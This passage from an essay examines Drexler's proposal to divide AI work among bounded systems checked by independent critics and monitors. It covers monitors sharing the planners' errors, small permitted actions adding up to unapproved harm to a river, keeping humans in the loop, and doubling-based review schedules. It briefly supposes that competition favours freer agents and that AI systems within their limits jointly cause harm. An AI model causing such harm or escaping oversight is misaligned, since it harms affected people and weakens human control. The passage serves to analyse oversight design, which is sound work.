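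Drexler's main evidence is that institutions already work this way. Nobody involved in a Moon landing understands every part of the spacecraft, yet planners, managers and inspectors can together get it there. He also argues that a system given a limited task has no general reason to gather power or resources, since doing the job well means using less. In an earlier essay, he gives building a factory as an example of work that can be divided this way, because it takes many skills and a long time. Driving a car suits a single system better because it requires quick decisions.

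The proposal depends on critics and monitors that don't share the planners' mistakes, so Drexler asks for diverse and independent ones. If all these systems learned the same wrong figure for the weld, the council would be choosing between plans with the same fault. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that he says little about when people would want agents with more freedom, or how such a world might go badly wrong. If a rival found that a system with fewer limits built factories faster, competition could both make people want freer agents and cause things to go badly wrong.

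### Small permitted decisions that add up

Even if every system stays within its limits, their combined effect can be one that nobody approved. Suppose a plan lets each factory take half a percent of a river's flow without separate approval. Ten factories take 5 percent. After the number of factories doubles four times, 160 factories take 80 percent, and fish are dying downstream even though each factory is within its limit.

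*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay by Elliot McKernon based on ideas by Justin Shovelain, argues that removing people makes harmful outcomes more likely. Workers can object to something harmful, and managers can respond, because they care about others and live with the results. A person operating pumps might notice dead fish and tell someone. The essay offers examples rather than measurements, and there are counterexamples. People worked at every level of the Soviet irrigation projects that dried up most of the Aral Sea. Keeping people involved gives a society more chances to notice a problem, but somebody with authority still has to act on it.

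A limit on the total would protect the river better than a limit on each factory. If all factories together could take no more than 20 percent of the flow, the 41st would have to find water elsewhere or ask for a new decision. But people can set such a limit only for a harm they have thought of, and a fast-growing economy would keep producing new harms.

People could make every permission expire when the economy has doubled, instead of after a fixed number of years. A thousandfold expansion would then require only ten general reviews. At each one, people would look at the combined effect of everything they had allowed, including effects that no rule mentioned, and decide what to allow during the next doubling. They would have a year to prepare each review if the economy doubled every year, but only ten days if it doubled every ten days, which is too short to find out, for example, how the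 last doubling had affected a river.

They would also have to decide in advance what happens if a review is late, as with a deadlocked vote on consumption. If construction stopped for a month and builders couldn't catch up afterwards, an economy that doubled about once a year would be roughly 5 percent smaller than it would have been. If that happened every year, a rival that never stopped would be about 75 percent larger after a decade.
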